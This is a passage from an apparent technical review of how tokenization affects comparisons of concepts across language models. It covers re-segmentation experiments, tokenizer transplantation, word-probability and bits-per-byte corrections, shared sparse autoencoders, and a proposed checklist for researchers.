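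Lesci and colleagues also estimated that a string gains much less from having its own token in their larger models. The percentages from twin models with one or two billion parameters are therefore poor estimates for today's leading models. The kinds of items that cause trouble may carry over better, as styled letters did.

### Twins can have different concepts

Twins have the same architecture and much the same training text, but their networks f differ because each learned from its own tokenizer's output. A difference in their behaviour therefore doesn't show whether the tokenizer had its effect during training or when the model was run.

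Most twins answered the plain version of a question correctly but often failed when the same question was written in styled letters. Except where the plain answer was a lucky guess, these are fairly clearly access failures. The XGLM twin avoided them only because its tokenizer restored the plain letters, so the gap between it and the others is no reason to think that they have different concepts of, for example, the capital of France.

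The arithmetic results are less clear. The Gemma-2 twin answered 17 questions correctly in English, so it could do most of the sums, but it answered only 8 correctly in Farsi. The tokenizer may have obscured the Farsi questions, or the way it split Farsi expressions for numbers in training may have made the network learn them less well.

When two models differ only in their tokenizer, a difference between them can still be a real difference in concepts, because the tokenizer can affect what a model learns in training. For example, of the small networks that learned six-digit addition with different tokenizers but were otherwise the same, only one learned the ten-step cycle.

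## What does cutting the same text differently for one model reveal?

Re-segmenting the same text for one model isolates the tokenizer's effect during use, because the network and the text stay the same. Any difference in the response must come from the segmentation or from random variation in the model's output. Comparing twin models can't separate this effect from the tokenizer's effect during training.

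### All the segmentations of a text

Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, give a formal definition of what a model would have to do to be independent of segmentation. For a text s, the set of all its segmentations is

Seg(s) = { t ∈ V* : decode(t) = s }

Here V* contains every finite sequence of tokens from the vocabulary V, and decode joins a sequence back into text. A network f is invariant to segmentation if, for any two members t<sub>1</sub> and t<sub>2</sub> of Seg(s),

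f(t<sub>1</sub>) ≈ f(t<sub>2</sub>)

In practice, researchers compare the canonical segmentation with a sample of the others and measure the change, for example as a drop in accuracy.

Zheng and colleagues use the word "cat" with a space in front, as it would appear in the middle of a sentence. These four characters have three places for a cut, so there are at most 2³ = 8 segmentations. With an underscore for the space, they are:

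- **One token:** _cat
- **Two tokens:** _ / cat, _c / at, _ca / t
- **Three tokens:** _ / c / at, _ / ca / t, _c / a / t
- **Four tokens:** _ / c / a / t

All eight are possible only if the vocabulary contains every piece. A text of n characters has at most 2<sup>n−1</sup> segmentations, which is more than half a million for 20 characters.

With an open model, the experimenter can pass token IDs straight to the network, which prevents the tokenizer from restoring the canonical segmentation. Closed models usually accept only text, so the experimenter has to change the characters, as with the commas in GPT-3.5's sums. *Say Anything but This* (2026) notes that spacing changes, typing errors and rare characters can trigger a different segmentation and change a model's behaviour. But the new characters may have their own effect, and separators can't produce every segmentation because they add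 tokens as well as moving the cuts.

### How well models cope in English

Zheng and colleagues tested three open, instruction-tuned models on 20 benchmarks. Instruction-tuned models are ones their developers have trained further to answer requests. In one condition, the researchers chose at random among all the segmentations that split the canonical tokens into smaller ones. In the other, they split the text into single characters. The table shows how much of its usual score each model kept, averaged over the benchmarks.

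| Model | Random segmentation | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Qwen's result is surprising because its training text contained almost only canonical segmentations. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) describes models as having approximate symmetry with some remaining sensitivity. They can still interpret text segmented in other ways, but their internal states and outputs change.

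The percentages somewhat overstate how much performance the model keeps, because guessing alone earns part of the score on multiple-choice questions. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions with four options, OLMo's accuracy fell from 85.4% to 36.4% when the text was split into single characters. It kept 43% of its score, but only 19% of its margin over the 25% that guessing would give.

Some tasks improved. Zheng and colleagues built several in which they expected the usual tokens to be a hindrance, and Llama-3.1-8B did better on all of them with another segmentation. Its accuracy on ten-digit sums nearly doubled when the digits were in threes from the right. For the other three tasks, the researchers used single characters:

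| Task | Usual tokens | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Count a word's most common letter | 66.5% | 73.5% |
| Find words whose initials form a given string | 49.7% | 57.4% |
| Choose the right description of a program | 68.6% | 82.9% |

The gain in letter counting seems to contradict Xu and Ma, who found no benefit from single-letter tokens, but their questions were mostly about letters that occurred once, while Zheng and colleagues always asked about the most common letter. Single characters don't help with every spelling task. On CUTE, an existing benchmark with many spelling tasks, the same Llama model's score fell from 68.0% to 52.7% when the text was split into single characters. Zheng and colleagues suggest that single characters helped with program code by giving the model more direct access to the spelling, but they did not test this.

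### Larger effects in other languages

Ghosh and Jyothi extended the test to 27 languages and six benchmarks. They split the whole question, including the instructions and answer options, into different tokens and measured how far accuracy fell relative to the usual score.

| Model | Drop, random segmentation | Drop, single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
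| Gemma-3-12B | 9.9% | 20.9% |

Llama's drops are about twice as large as those Zheng and colleagues found for the same model in English, though the benchmarks differ. The new study also found smaller drops in English than in Basque and Hungarian. Comparing two models by re-segmentation could therefore give different results in another language.

Re-segmented text usually has more tokens, which might itself make it harder for a model. To check this, Ghosh and Jyothi repeated one benchmark with segmentations that had nearly as many tokens as the canonical one. They conclude that the gap in accuracy largely persists. Their figures for segmentations up to 5% longer give an average loss of 2.8 percentage points over 24 languages, from almost nothing in English and Chinese to 7.8 points in Hungarian. With unrestricted random segmentations, Qwen3-8B lost 6.5 points on this benchmark. The position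 of the cuts therefore matters even when the number of tokens is nearly the same, but the loss is much smaller. Length may not explain the rest of the loss, because a segmentation of nearly the usual length probably also keeps more of the usual tokens.

A small drop can also mean that the text had few alternative segmentations. Qwen3's tokenizer already splits Gujarati almost into single characters, so a typical sentence has only about 13 possible segmentations, compared with roughly 10<sup>60</sup> under Gemma 3's tokenizer. On the science questions in Gujarati, random re-segmentation lowered Qwen's score by 1.7 percentage points and Gemma's by 4.2. Qwen would look more robust, although it received nearly the same tokens as before. Ghosh and Jyothi left Gujarati and eight similar languages out of their main analysis for this reason.

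They also took each model's final activations at the last token of a sentence in one language and searched for the most similar activations among sentences in another language. In all three models, the search found the correct translation most often with canonical tokens. The segmentation can therefore change where a sentence lies among a model's representations, as well as the model's answer.

### What a recovery shows

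If a model's wrong answer becomes right when the same text is segmented differently, the unchanged network must already have had what the correct answer required. The original failure was therefore an access failure, as with the repaired glitch tokens.

Average scores can hide such recoveries. If R is the share of questions that change from wrong to right and L the share that change from right to wrong, the change in accuracy is

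Δ = R − L

Llama's accuracy on long sums rose by 33.7 percentage points, so at least 33.7% of the sums changed from wrong to right. R can be well above zero even on a benchmark where accuracy falls, so comparing the answers question by question is worthwhile.

Not every recovered answer is a real recovery, though. Suppose a model knows nothing about a question with four options, and an experimenter tries ten segmentations. If each one produced an independent guess, the chance of at least one correct answer would be

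1 − (3/4)<sup>10</sup> ≈ 94%

The experimenter can avoid this by choosing the segmentation in advance, or by choosing it on one set of questions and testing it on another. Grouping digits in threes from the right meets this standard, because a single rule with a reason behind it improved accuracy on a thousand sums.

Re-segmentation can also raise a score for reasons unrelated to the question. Qwen3-4B scored only 25.9% on one of Ghosh and Jyothi's multiple-choice benchmarks, and random re-segmentation raised that score by about 27% in relative terms. But this small model often did not follow the instruction on how to answer, and Ghosh and Jyothi regard its scores as arbitrary. The new tokens may only have changed how often it answered in the required form.

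### Why a failure shows much less

If a model answers correctly with its usual tokens but wrongly with others, the wrong answer doesn't suggest that the concept is missing, since the model used it to answer correctly. If the model answers wrongly under both segmentations, it may lack the concept, or the second segmentation may remove the original obstacle but be so unfamiliar that it creates a new one. A wrong answer that becomes correct under a new segmentation is therefore good evidence that the model had trouble accessing the concept, but one that stays wrong is only weak evidence that the model lacks it.

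Zheng and colleagues identified one possible obstacle. They gave Llama-3.1-8B correctly spelled words split into single characters and asked it to repeat them, correcting any errors. It succeeded with about 92% of the words. In a second test, the model saw a word split this way next to a real misspelling in normal tokens and had to say which one was misspelled. It was right 55.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So the model could read the words but could hardly tell an unusual segmentation from a spelling mistake.

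This may explain why base models, which have had no instruction tuning, did so badly. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B repeated 90.8% of the words, almost as many as the tuned version. But when base models continued a text in single characters, they produced sentences such as "I aam glade tio hear". Zheng and colleagues think that a base model imitates the apparent mistakes in the text because its task is to continue in the same style. An instruction-tuned model has learned to write a fluent answer whatever the request looks like.

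To test this idea, they tuned a small Llama model in several ways. It handled text split into single characters as long as a template separated the request from the answer. When they removed the template, the share of correctly spelled words in its output fell from 79% to 7%. A researcher who re-segments text for a base model and gets nonsense should therefore first check whether the model can repeat the words. If it can, the nonsense doesn't show that it failed to understand them.

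### Making other segmentations familiar

Training a model on unusual segmentations before the test can reduce the asymmetry. In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on questions about words, such as which of four words ends in a given letter. After fine-tuning with canonical tokens only, the model's accuracy was 94.0%, but it fell by 29.8 percentage points when the questions were segmented randomly. When the fine-tuning data had an average of one extra split for every two tokens, accuracy was 94.8% and fell by only 0.5 points with random segmentation.

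Steger and colleagues also ran a harsher test than random segmentation, using a search that kept changing the segmentation to make a wrong answer more likely. It lowered the canonically tuned model's accuracy from 94% to 6.1% without changing a character of the questions. Models trained on varied segmentations did better, and the best method kept accuracy at 69.6%.

StochasTok, an earlier method of picking segmentations, repeatedly splits a token into two smaller tokens. It can never split "revolution" into re/vol/ution, because it would first have to produce "revol" or "volution", and neither is in the vocabulary. Steger and colleagues' methods include such segmentations and choose among them more evenly, which gave more protection against the search.

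Training on varied segmentations also changed the model's internal representations. Steger and colleagues took common English words, drew 50 segmentations of each, and compared the activations h at the word's last token with those for the canonical segmentation:

d = ‖ h(t)/‖h(t)‖ − h(T(s))/‖h(T(s))‖ ‖

Dividing by the length leaves only the direction of the activations. The distance d is 0 if the directions are the same and about 1.41 if they are at right angles. On average, d was smaller in models trained on varied segmentations, so their representation of a word depended less on how it was split. This is desirable for comparing concepts, but a network that represented all words alike would also have a low d, so d needs to be compared with the distances between different words.

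Ghosh and Jyothi's own attempt at such training had much less effect. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,116 English science questions and tested it in all their languages. Training on 30 variously segmented copies of each question raised accuracy on randomly segmented questions from 71.8% to 74.8%. Training on 30 identical canonical copies raised it to 73.7%, so most of the gain came from repetition. The relative drop in accuracy from re-segmentation was 8.6% after the varied training, compared with 8.5% before any training. These figures show that the model became better at the questions without depending less on its tokens, although Ghosh and Jyothi present the method as an effective remedy. Part of the reason may be that they used a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) 40 times lower than Steger and colleagues did.

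Another drawback of fine-tuning for comparing concepts is that it changes the network under study, whereas putting re-segmented examples in the prompt does not. Steger and colleagues gave an eight-billion-parameter Llama model ten solved examples before each question about words. When the examples were segmented canonically, the model's accuracy was 83.9% on canonically segmented questions and 70.3% on randomly segmented ones. Segmenting the examples randomly too raised accuracy on randomly segmented questions to 81.7%. On ARC-Easy, the same change raised accuracy on re-segmented questions from 71.3% to 75.2%. Much of the original loss on the word questions was therefore due to unfamiliarity with the segmentation, and ten examples removed most of that loss.

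### Giving a model another model's vocabulary

Re-segmentation can use only the tokens a model already has. Tokenizer transplantation gives a trained model another model's vocabulary, so researchers can feed two different networks the same tokens. However, the receiving network has no embeddings for the new tokens.

Goddard and Fernandes Neto (2025), in *Training-Free Tokenizer Transplantation via Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*, estimate these embeddings without any training. Tokens that both vocabularies contain keep the embeddings that they have in the receiving model, or base. For every other token, the method works in two steps:

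1. In the donor model, it approximates the token's embedding as a weighted sum of a few shared tokens: e<sub>donor</sub>(t) ≈ Σ α<sub>j</sub> e<sub>donor</sub>(j).
2. In the base model, it adds up the embeddings of the same shared tokens with the same weights: e<sub>new</sub>(t) = Σ α<sub>j</sub> e<sub>base</sub>(j).

The method picks the shared tokens one at a time, usually up to 64, always taking the one that best matches what the sum still lacks. With eight tokens, the mixture for the Chinese character for fluorine included "fluoride", "lithium" and the character for oxygen, but also the fragments "aa" and "ann". The results are only plausible approximations of the embeddings that the base model would have learned.

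The transplant worked fairly well for general knowledge. When Mistral NeMo was given Llama 3's vocabulary, its score on MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects, fell only from 64.5% to 62.2%. The results were worse for mathematics. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, before and after the transplant.

| Base model | Donor of the tokenizer | Digits in a token | Before | After |
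|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral NeMo 12B | Llama 3 | one, then up to three | 55.9% | 14.6% |
| Llama 3 1B | Qwen 2.5 | up to three, then one | 6.8% | 1.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Mistral NeMo | one both times | 82.6% | 78.0% |

The scores fell by 74% and 79% when the digit schemes differed, and by less than 6% when they matched. The Llama result is weak evidence because the model could solve hardly any of the problems to begin with. Still, the other two rows differ widely, and the transplanted models with mismatched schemes often gave single-digit answers to problems that needed more digits.

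Goddard and Fernandes Neto suspect that the approximated number embeddings distort what the network has learned about numbers. This could well be true of Mistral NeMo, which had only ten number tokens and received about 1,100 new ones. It can't explain the Llama result, because Llama already had a token for each digit and kept those embeddings. Setting all the new embeddings to zero gave exactly the same score on GSM8K. Llama's result more likely arose because the network received numbers in a segmentation it was not used to, much as in ordinary re-segmentation.

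Transplantation is a cruder intervention than re-segmentation because it changes the segmentation and part of the network at once, whereas re-segmentation compares f(t<sub>1</sub>) with f(t<sub>2</sub>) in one unchanged network. Even the transplant with matching digits lowered Qwen's score on AGIEval, a collection of exam questions, from 56.4% to 44.2%, and we can't tell from this result how much of the loss comes from the new cuts and how much from poor embeddings. Further training can repair some of the damage, but it changes the network even more. In Mistral NeMo, the layers that process the embeddings were the same before and after the transplant, so the model's collapse in mathematics is not evidence that it lacked the number concepts it had used to solve more than half of the problems.

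## How can answers and activations be compared when tokens do not line up?

Giving one model another model's vocabulary makes their tokens line up, but it also changes the network under study. Most researchers leave both models as they are and correct for the mismatch in tokens when they calculate how similar the models are. An unsuitable calculation can make the models appear to differ where they agree.

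### One answer in one token or two

Models give probabilities to tokens, so the probability of a longer answer is a product. If x is the question and the tokenizer splits the answer y into the tokens t<sub>1</sub>, …, t<sub>n</sub>, then

p(y | x) = p(t<sub>1</sub> | x) · p(t<sub>2</sub> | x, t<sub>1</sub>) · … · p(t<sub>n</sub> | x, t<sub>1</sub>, …, t<sub>n−1</sub>)

Suppose two models are continuing the text "From the window she could see the", and both give "runway" a probability of 0.45, "airport" 0.40 and "airfield" 0.10. Model A has a single token for each of these words, while model B splits two of them into air/port and air/field. B gives "air" a probability of 0.50, followed by "port" with 0.80 or "field" with 0.20. The table shows several ways to score "airport". Each score is −log<sub>2</sub> of the probability, in bits, so a likelier answer has a lower score.

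| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | airport | air / port |
| Probability of the first token | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Probability of the whole word | 0.40 | 0.50 · 0.80 = 0.40 |
| Cost of the whole word | 1.32 bits | 1.32 bits |
| Average cost per token | 1.32 bits | 0.66 bits |

The models agree on the whole word, but averaging per token makes B look much more confident than A. Comparing only first tokens makes B seem to rank "airport" above "runway", by 0.50 to 0.45, while A ranks "runway" higher.

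Even the models' written answers can differ. Many tests have a model pick the most probable token at every step, so A would write "runway" while B would write "air" and then "port", although both give the same probability to every whole word. Sampling many answers from each model's probabilities avoids this problem, because both would write "airport" about 40% of the time. It also works with commercial models that return only text.

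The product of the token probabilities covers only the canonical segmentation, but a string's full probability is the sum over all its segmentations. Schaeffer and Koyejo cite earlier work which found that the canonical segmentation usually accounts for almost all of this sum. The exceptions were text unlike the training data and long, complex words, which tokenizers also tend to split differently.

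### Where a word ends

Calculating the probability of a word, and not just of a string, requires a further correction. Most tokenizers attach a space to the word that follows it, so B's token is "air" with a space in front, and nothing in it marks the end of the word. B gives this token a probability of 0.50, although in this example B never writes "air" as a separate word. B's products for "air", "airport", "airfield" and "runway" add up to 0.50 + 0.40 + 0.10 + 0.45 = 1.45, but the probabilities of words that exclude each other cannot total more than 1.

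The correction follows from the rules of conditional probability. If c is the preceding text and w the word, then

P(w | c) = p(tokens of w | c) · p(end | c, w) / p(end | c)

Here p(end | …) is the total probability of the tokens that can follow a finished word: punctuation marks, the end-of-text marker, and tokens that start with a space. Multiplying by p(end | c, w) removes cases where the word continues. For B's "air" this factor is 0, so the word's probability falls from 0.50 to 0, and the probabilities of the four words add up to 0.95 again.

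The division corrects the probability at the start of the word. After "the", a model might continue with "re" to make "there", so the probability of a token with a space in front includes the probability that "the" is already complete. If the question assumes that "the" is complete, dividing by p(end | c) removes that factor. Schaeffer and Koyejo list Pimentel and Meister's 2024 paper, *How to compute the probability of a word*, among the methods that convert token probabilities exactly.

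The boundary between a question and its answer can cause similar trouble. With the TokenMonster and BLOOM tokenizers, tokenizing a question and answer together sometimes produces a sequence that doesn't begin with the tokens of the question alone. The usual calculation may then leave out part of the answer or include part of the question.

### Bits per byte

For longer texts, the usual remedy is to divide the total cost by the number of bytes, which depends only on the text. If a text has B bytes and the tokenizer splits it into N tokens, then

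bits per byte = (1/B) · Σ −log<sub>2</sub> p(t<sub>k</sub> | t<sub>1</sub>, …, t<sub>k−1</sub>) = (N/B) · (average bits per token)

"Airport" with its space has eight bytes, so both models in the example score 1.32/8 ≈ 0.17. Two models that assign the same probability to any given text always get the same score.

Many papers therefore call bits per byte independent of the tokenizer. Schaeffer and Koyejo object that it fails a simple test, because models that have learned nothing should tie. An untrained model gives every token in a vocabulary of V tokens about the same probability, so each token costs log<sub>2</sub> V bits and the score is

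(N/B) · log<sub>2</sub> V

A larger vocabulary splits a text into fewer tokens, but each token takes more bits to encode. On English web text, the score was lowest, at 3.24 bits per byte, with a vocabulary of 24,114 tokens, and rose to 3.93 with a vocabulary of about a million. These figures imply that each token took 37% more bits, while the text needed only 12% fewer tokens. The score was lowest at a vocabulary of 504 tokens for Hindi and 117,360 for Russian, while Chinese showed no minimum up to about a million.

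The networks are untrained, but their vocabularies already contain information about the language because BPE built the tokens from frequent strings. Random tokens therefore look more like English than random bytes do. If a tokenizer cut text into blocks of equal length, with a token for every possible block, an untrained model would always score exactly 8 bits per byte.

Schaeffer and Koyejo also prove that no measure can meet all three of these conditions:

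- With a given tokenizer, only the true probabilities get the best score.
- Models that make the same predictions get the same score, whatever their tokenizers.
- Untrained models tie.

This is because untrained models with different tokenizers make different predictions. If a text came from one of these models, that model's predictions would be the true ones. A measure that met the first two conditions would therefore have to score that model above the other, so the two could not tie.

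Bits per byte meets the first two conditions and is the right choice for testing whether two models predict the same things. The objection matters little for that purpose, but it matters more for measuring how much each network has learned, because part of a low score may come from the vocabulary. The test with untrained models doesn't show how large that part is after training.

Another proposed measure subtracts the loss that each token would have if it were predicted from its frequency alone. Its supporters pointed out that it had a correlation of 0.989 with bits per character across 56 results. Schaeffer and Koyejo found that this was mostly because larger models did better on both measures. When they controlled for model size, the correlation fell to 0.057. The measure also gives different scores to models with identical predictions if their tokenizers differ, so it is unsuitable for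 checking whether models agree.

### Format, decision and rendering

A difference in cost doesn't have to mean that the models prefer different answers. Schaeffer and Koyejo split the cost of a correct answer to a multiple-choice question into three parts:

−log<sub>2</sub> p(y) = −log<sub>2</sub> P(F) − log<sub>2</sub> P(c | F) − log<sub>2</sub> P(y | c, F)

F means that the model answers with one of the options, c is the correct option, and y is the exact wording in the answer key. The format part measures how unlikely the model is to give any listed option, the decision part measures how unlikely it is to then choose the correct one, and the rendering part measures how unlikely it is to then word that option exactly as the key does.

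Suppose a model is asked whether planes land at an airport or a harbour. It names one of these options in 50% of its answers. Of those answers, 80% name the airport, and half of these say "airport" rather than "an airport". The exact answer "airport" therefore has a probability of 0.5 · 0.8 · 0.5 = 0.20 and a surprisal of 1 + 0.32 + 1 = 2.32 bits. If a second model named either option only 5% of the time but was otherwise the same, the surprisal would rise to 5.64 bits, although it would still choose the airport in 80% of the answers that named an option.

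A forced choice removes this difference. The experimenter fixes one complete string for each option, computes each string's probability, and takes the most probable string as the answer. Because each option has only one wording, the rendering part is zero. The format part depends on the sum of the options' probabilities, and the decision part depends on each option's share of that sum. The most probable option always has the largest share, so the choice depends only on the decision part. For example, dividing every probability by ten changes the sum but not the shares, so the choice stays the same.

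Schaeffer and Koyejo's finding that tokenizers mostly affect the format part rests on sixteen comparisons across four benchmarks, two groups of models and two scoring methods. In eight, the models chose a letter such as A or B. All the models were at chance on these, so the decision part could hardly vary, and the comparisons are weak evidence. In the other eight, the models scored the full text of each answer. For each additional bit per byte, the decision part rose by 0.03 to 0.46 bits, and the format part accounted for the rest.

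The two highest figures in one group came from HellaSwag, where a model must choose the right ending for a passage, and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. People wrote HellaSwag's correct endings, and a language model wrote the wrong ones. Schaeffer and Koyejo suggest that a model which predicts human writing better therefore gains more on the correct ending. If so, the model's choice partly reflects who wrote the ending.

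The decision part also depends on how many tokens each option has. An untrained model always gives the highest probability to the option with the fewest tokens. With a vocabulary of 39,000 tokens, one extra token makes an option 39,000 times less probable. On MMLU, the decision part for an untrained model averaged 40 bits, although a random choice among four options would give only 2 bits. The model's accuracy stayed near chance because the correct answers were not consistently shorter or longer than the wrong ones.

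Some tests try to correct for length by dividing each option's negative log-probability by its number of characters. An untrained model then gives the best score to the option with the fewest tokens per character, so the tokenizer still affects the result. Training should weaken this bias but may not remove it. "Dihydrogen" takes two tokens in Gemma-2 and four in GPT-4o, so any remaining bias toward fewer tokens could lead the two models to different answers even in a forced choice.

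### Matching activations by text

Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, extended the crosscoder study's way of pairing activations to four models. It matches stretches of text, or windows, instead of individual tokens. Suppose one tokenizer has "1989" as a single token and another splits it into 198/9. For the text "in 1989 the", the method works like this:

1. Both sequences start with "in", so the algorithm pairs these tokens.
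2. The next tokens are "1989" and "198", which differ. The algorithm extends the window with the shorter text and gets "198" + "9".
3. Both windows now contain "1989". The algorithm closes them and keeps each model's activation at the last token, which is "1989" in one model and "9" in the other.
4. It continues with "the".

The last token is the natural choice because the second model has not processed the whole year until it reaches the "9". The algorithm ignores differences in capitalization and spacing, and it skips the rest of a passage if a window grows beyond 16 tokens.

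In English web text, only 9 of about 11,500 passages failed to align completely. Seven of them contained Khmer, Hebrew or Lao text, where some tokenizers split single characters into several bytes. An incomplete character can't match anything, so a series of them can exceed the limit. The other two contained 17-digit codes that Qwen3 and Gemma 3 split into single digits. A comparison of numbers or non-Latin text could therefore lose many more items.

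Even with matching by text, one model may already have combined the parts of a word at the last token while another has not. This difficulty also affects the crosscoder study.

### How well features agree across four models

Ognev and colleagues used the matched activations to look for features common to Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that describes an activation as a combination of a few features from a long list. Researchers usually train a separate SAE for each model and then look for similar features across them. SharedSAE instead has a single list of 32,768 features for all four models, with 128 active at a time. Each model has its own encoder to turn activations into features and its own decoder to turn features back into activations.

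Half of the time during training, the four models together determine which features are active. The rest of the time, one randomly selected model determines this for all the others. Training also rewards reconstructing each model's activations from the other models' features. In the main test of agreement, each model determines its active features independently.

At a typical position, all four models had about 59 of their 128 selected features in common, compared with about 3 by chance. The median correlation between a feature's activation strengths in different models was 0.785. When the researchers instead trained a separate SAE for each model and paired every feature with its best match in another model, the median was 0.428.

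Two SAEs trained on the same model from different random starting values reached only 0.77 when matched this way, so some of the disagreement between separate SAEs comes from the SAEs rather than the models. The lower figure therefore doesn't mean that the models have mostly different concepts.

However, some of the agreement is built in, because SharedSAE's training directly encourages the models to choose the same features and activate them to a similar degree. In an earlier, smaller experiment, leaving out the reconstruction of one model from another lowered the correlation from 0.874 to 0.698. Much of the agreement remained, but the models still had to use the same features during training.

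Ognev and colleagues also trained the list on three models, froze it, and then trained only an encoder and decoder for the fourth. The median correlation was again 0.785. This is better evidence because the fourth model had no influence on the list. But its encoder was still trained using the features derived from the other three, so the test doesn't completely remove the built-in agreement.

The tokenizers are probably a minor obstacle in these experiments, because 93% of the windows had one token in every model. The overall figures are therefore weak evidence of agreement on words and numbers that the tokenizers split differently. The researchers found similar agreement for rare and common tokens, but they didn't separate windows with one token from those with several.

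Written descriptions of the features often carried over from one model to another, even though training did not directly optimise the features' meaning. Descriptions with a clarity score of at least 0.9 in one model averaged 0.85 across all four, although only 17% of the features had such a description. The features' effects on the models' output agreed less, with scores correlating at just 0.48 between models. Two models can therefore share a feature but use it differently, so matching concepts by steering may give a different result from matching them by activations. These results cover only English text and models with about one or two billion parameters.

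### Concepts that begin with the same token

If a list of the tokens that a direction promotes includes "black", that token alone doesn't show whether the direction represents "black hole" or "black coffee". A model that splits a phrase or name into several tokens may therefore seem to have a vaguer concept of it than a model that has a single token for it.

Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, avoid this problem by reading activations after the phrase has ended. They ask the model to keep a phrase such as "black hole" in mind, then add an unrelated sentence about Paris being the capital of France. They average the activations over selected positions in that sentence and subtract the activation typical of those positions. This gives a direction for the whole phrase, which they can compare with the model's activation in another text.

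To test whether the direction contains more than the first token, they used 37 pairs of concepts that begin with the same token. Each concept had a text that required it without naming it. A pair counted as correct only if the activation from each text was closer to its own concept than to the other. Guessing would get about nine pairs right. The table shows the results for three of the models, along with those of two simpler methods that use the directions of individual tokens.

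| Model | Whole phrase | Average of its tokens | First token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22 | 18 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 26 | 7 | 0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 19 | 7 | 0 |

The first token necessarily scores 0 because it gives both concepts the same direction. The average of the tokens did almost as well as the whole phrase in Llama, but much worse in the other two models. In two larger models, the method got 25 and 26 pairs right. The method therefore distinguishes many of these concepts, but a failure is not good evidence that a model lacks the distinction, because the method missed about a third of the pairs even in the best cases. The models also may not always have represented the required concept when they processed the texts.

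A second test changed only the segmentation. Gong and colleagues took 500 words that are single tokens in all five models and split each into two tokens, for example air/port. They derived a direction from each split word and searched the directions of the 500 original tokens for the most similar one. The closest match was the same word in 98.0% to 99.8% of cases, but in only 29.0% to 58.2% when they used the direction of the first piece alone. By the time the model processes the later sentence, it evidently represents "airport" in much the same way whether the word was one token or two.

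Gong and colleagues tested each model separately, but their approach could also help compare concepts between models, because the later sentence can consist of words that both tokenizers keep whole. The experimenter could then read both models at the same word, even if one received the concept as one token and the other as four.

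## What should be checked before concluding that two models' concepts differ?

When two models answer differently, a researcher can test whether their tokenizers are responsible before concluding anything about their concepts. The procedure below starts with the easiest checks. The order and combination of steps are a proposal, and some steps have more published support than others.

| Step | Support |
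|---|---|
| 1. Record how each tokenizer splits every item | Published recommendation, seldom followed |
| 2. Remove items with under-trained tokens | Published detection methods; their use in comparing concepts is a proposal |
| 3. Compare the models on matched items, which both tokenizers split the same way | Published for the embeddings of names |
| 4. Re-segment the other items | Many published experiments on single models; their use in comparing two models' concepts is a proposal |
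| 5. Add tasks that need the concept but not digits or spelling | Proposal |
| 6. Compare the remaining gap with the variation between repeated runs | Published for comparisons of tokenizers |
| 7. Look for the concept inside both models | Published methods with known weaknesses |

The steps in this section all use one example with invented figures. Model A splits numbers into single digits, and model B splits them into groups of three digits from the left. On 1,000 additions of seven- to nine-digit numbers, A gets 95% right and B gets 40%. The question is whether B has a poorer concept of addition.

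### Record the cuts, not just the counts

Baeumel and colleagues recommend reporting a model's tokenization alongside its architecture, size and training data. A comparison of concepts should record the exact string for each item, including capitals and any leading space, and every place the tokenizer splits it. It should record the same details for the expected answer, since its segmentation also matters. This is not always possible, because some tokenizers are closed or undisclosed. For that reason, Baeumel and colleagues could not establish how the models split numbers in 6 of the 120 papers they surveyed.

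The researcher also has to decide what counts as one item. The same choice arises in studies that use language models to predict how hard people find a text, because these studies usually concern words but the models assign probabilities to tokens. *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (Kiegeland, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should state their unit of analysis explicitly and treat tokenization as an implementation detail. In the example, the unit is a whole sum, so the score is the share of sums with a completely correct answer.

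Equal token counts don't show that two tokenizers split a text in the same places. The number 8302080 has three tokens whether a tokenizer groups its digits from the left or from the right, but regrouping nearly doubled Llama's accuracy on long sums. *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026) relied on token counts when it compared a Gemma model's internal features for the same sentences in Latin and Cyrillic script. The counts differed by only one or two on average, and the difference was almost unrelated to how much the features overlapped (r = 0.055). The paper concludes that this rules out tokenization as an explanation, but it rules out only a simple effect of length, because a Latin and a Cyrillic sentence with ten tokens each may have hardly any token in common. This problem affects findings of difference between the scripts more than findings of similarity, since different tokens can't easily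 make features agree.

### What matched items leave out

Step 2 removes nothing in the example, because B's number tokens are all common. In other tests, the researcher should decide which items to remove before looking at the answers, and remove the same items for both models. Otherwise the researcher could easily remove only the items that weaken a result.

Both models receive matched items as the same tokens, so a difference in their answers cannot come from how those items were split. But A and B never split a seven-digit number the same way, and the only matched sums are those like 3 + 4 = 7, where every number has one digit. If both models get 99% of these sums right, that shows B can add one-digit numbers, but not whether it can add long ones.

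Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, carried out a much larger comparison on matched items. They took 7,460 first names that were single tokens in the tokenizers of seven model families, including Llama, Gemma and Qwen, and compared the names' embeddings across 17 models. Their measure, linear CKA, tests whether the same names are close together in two models, even if the embeddings differ in length:

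CKA(X, Y) = ‖X<sup>T</sup>Y‖² / ( ‖X<sup>T</sup>X‖ · ‖Y<sup>T</sup>Y‖ )

X and Y are the two models' tables of embeddings, with one row per name and each column's average subtracted. ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result is 1 if the names have the same pattern of similarities in both models and 0 if the patterns are unrelated.

The average was 0.694 for two models from the same family and 0.544 for two from different families. None of the names was split, so splitting can't explain this gap. But the tokenizer may still have contributed during training, because the embedding of "Emily" depends on the tokens around the name in the training text, and each family splits that text differently. Nayeem and Rafiei mention tokenizer design as one possible reason for the gap, along with shared lineage, architecture and training data.

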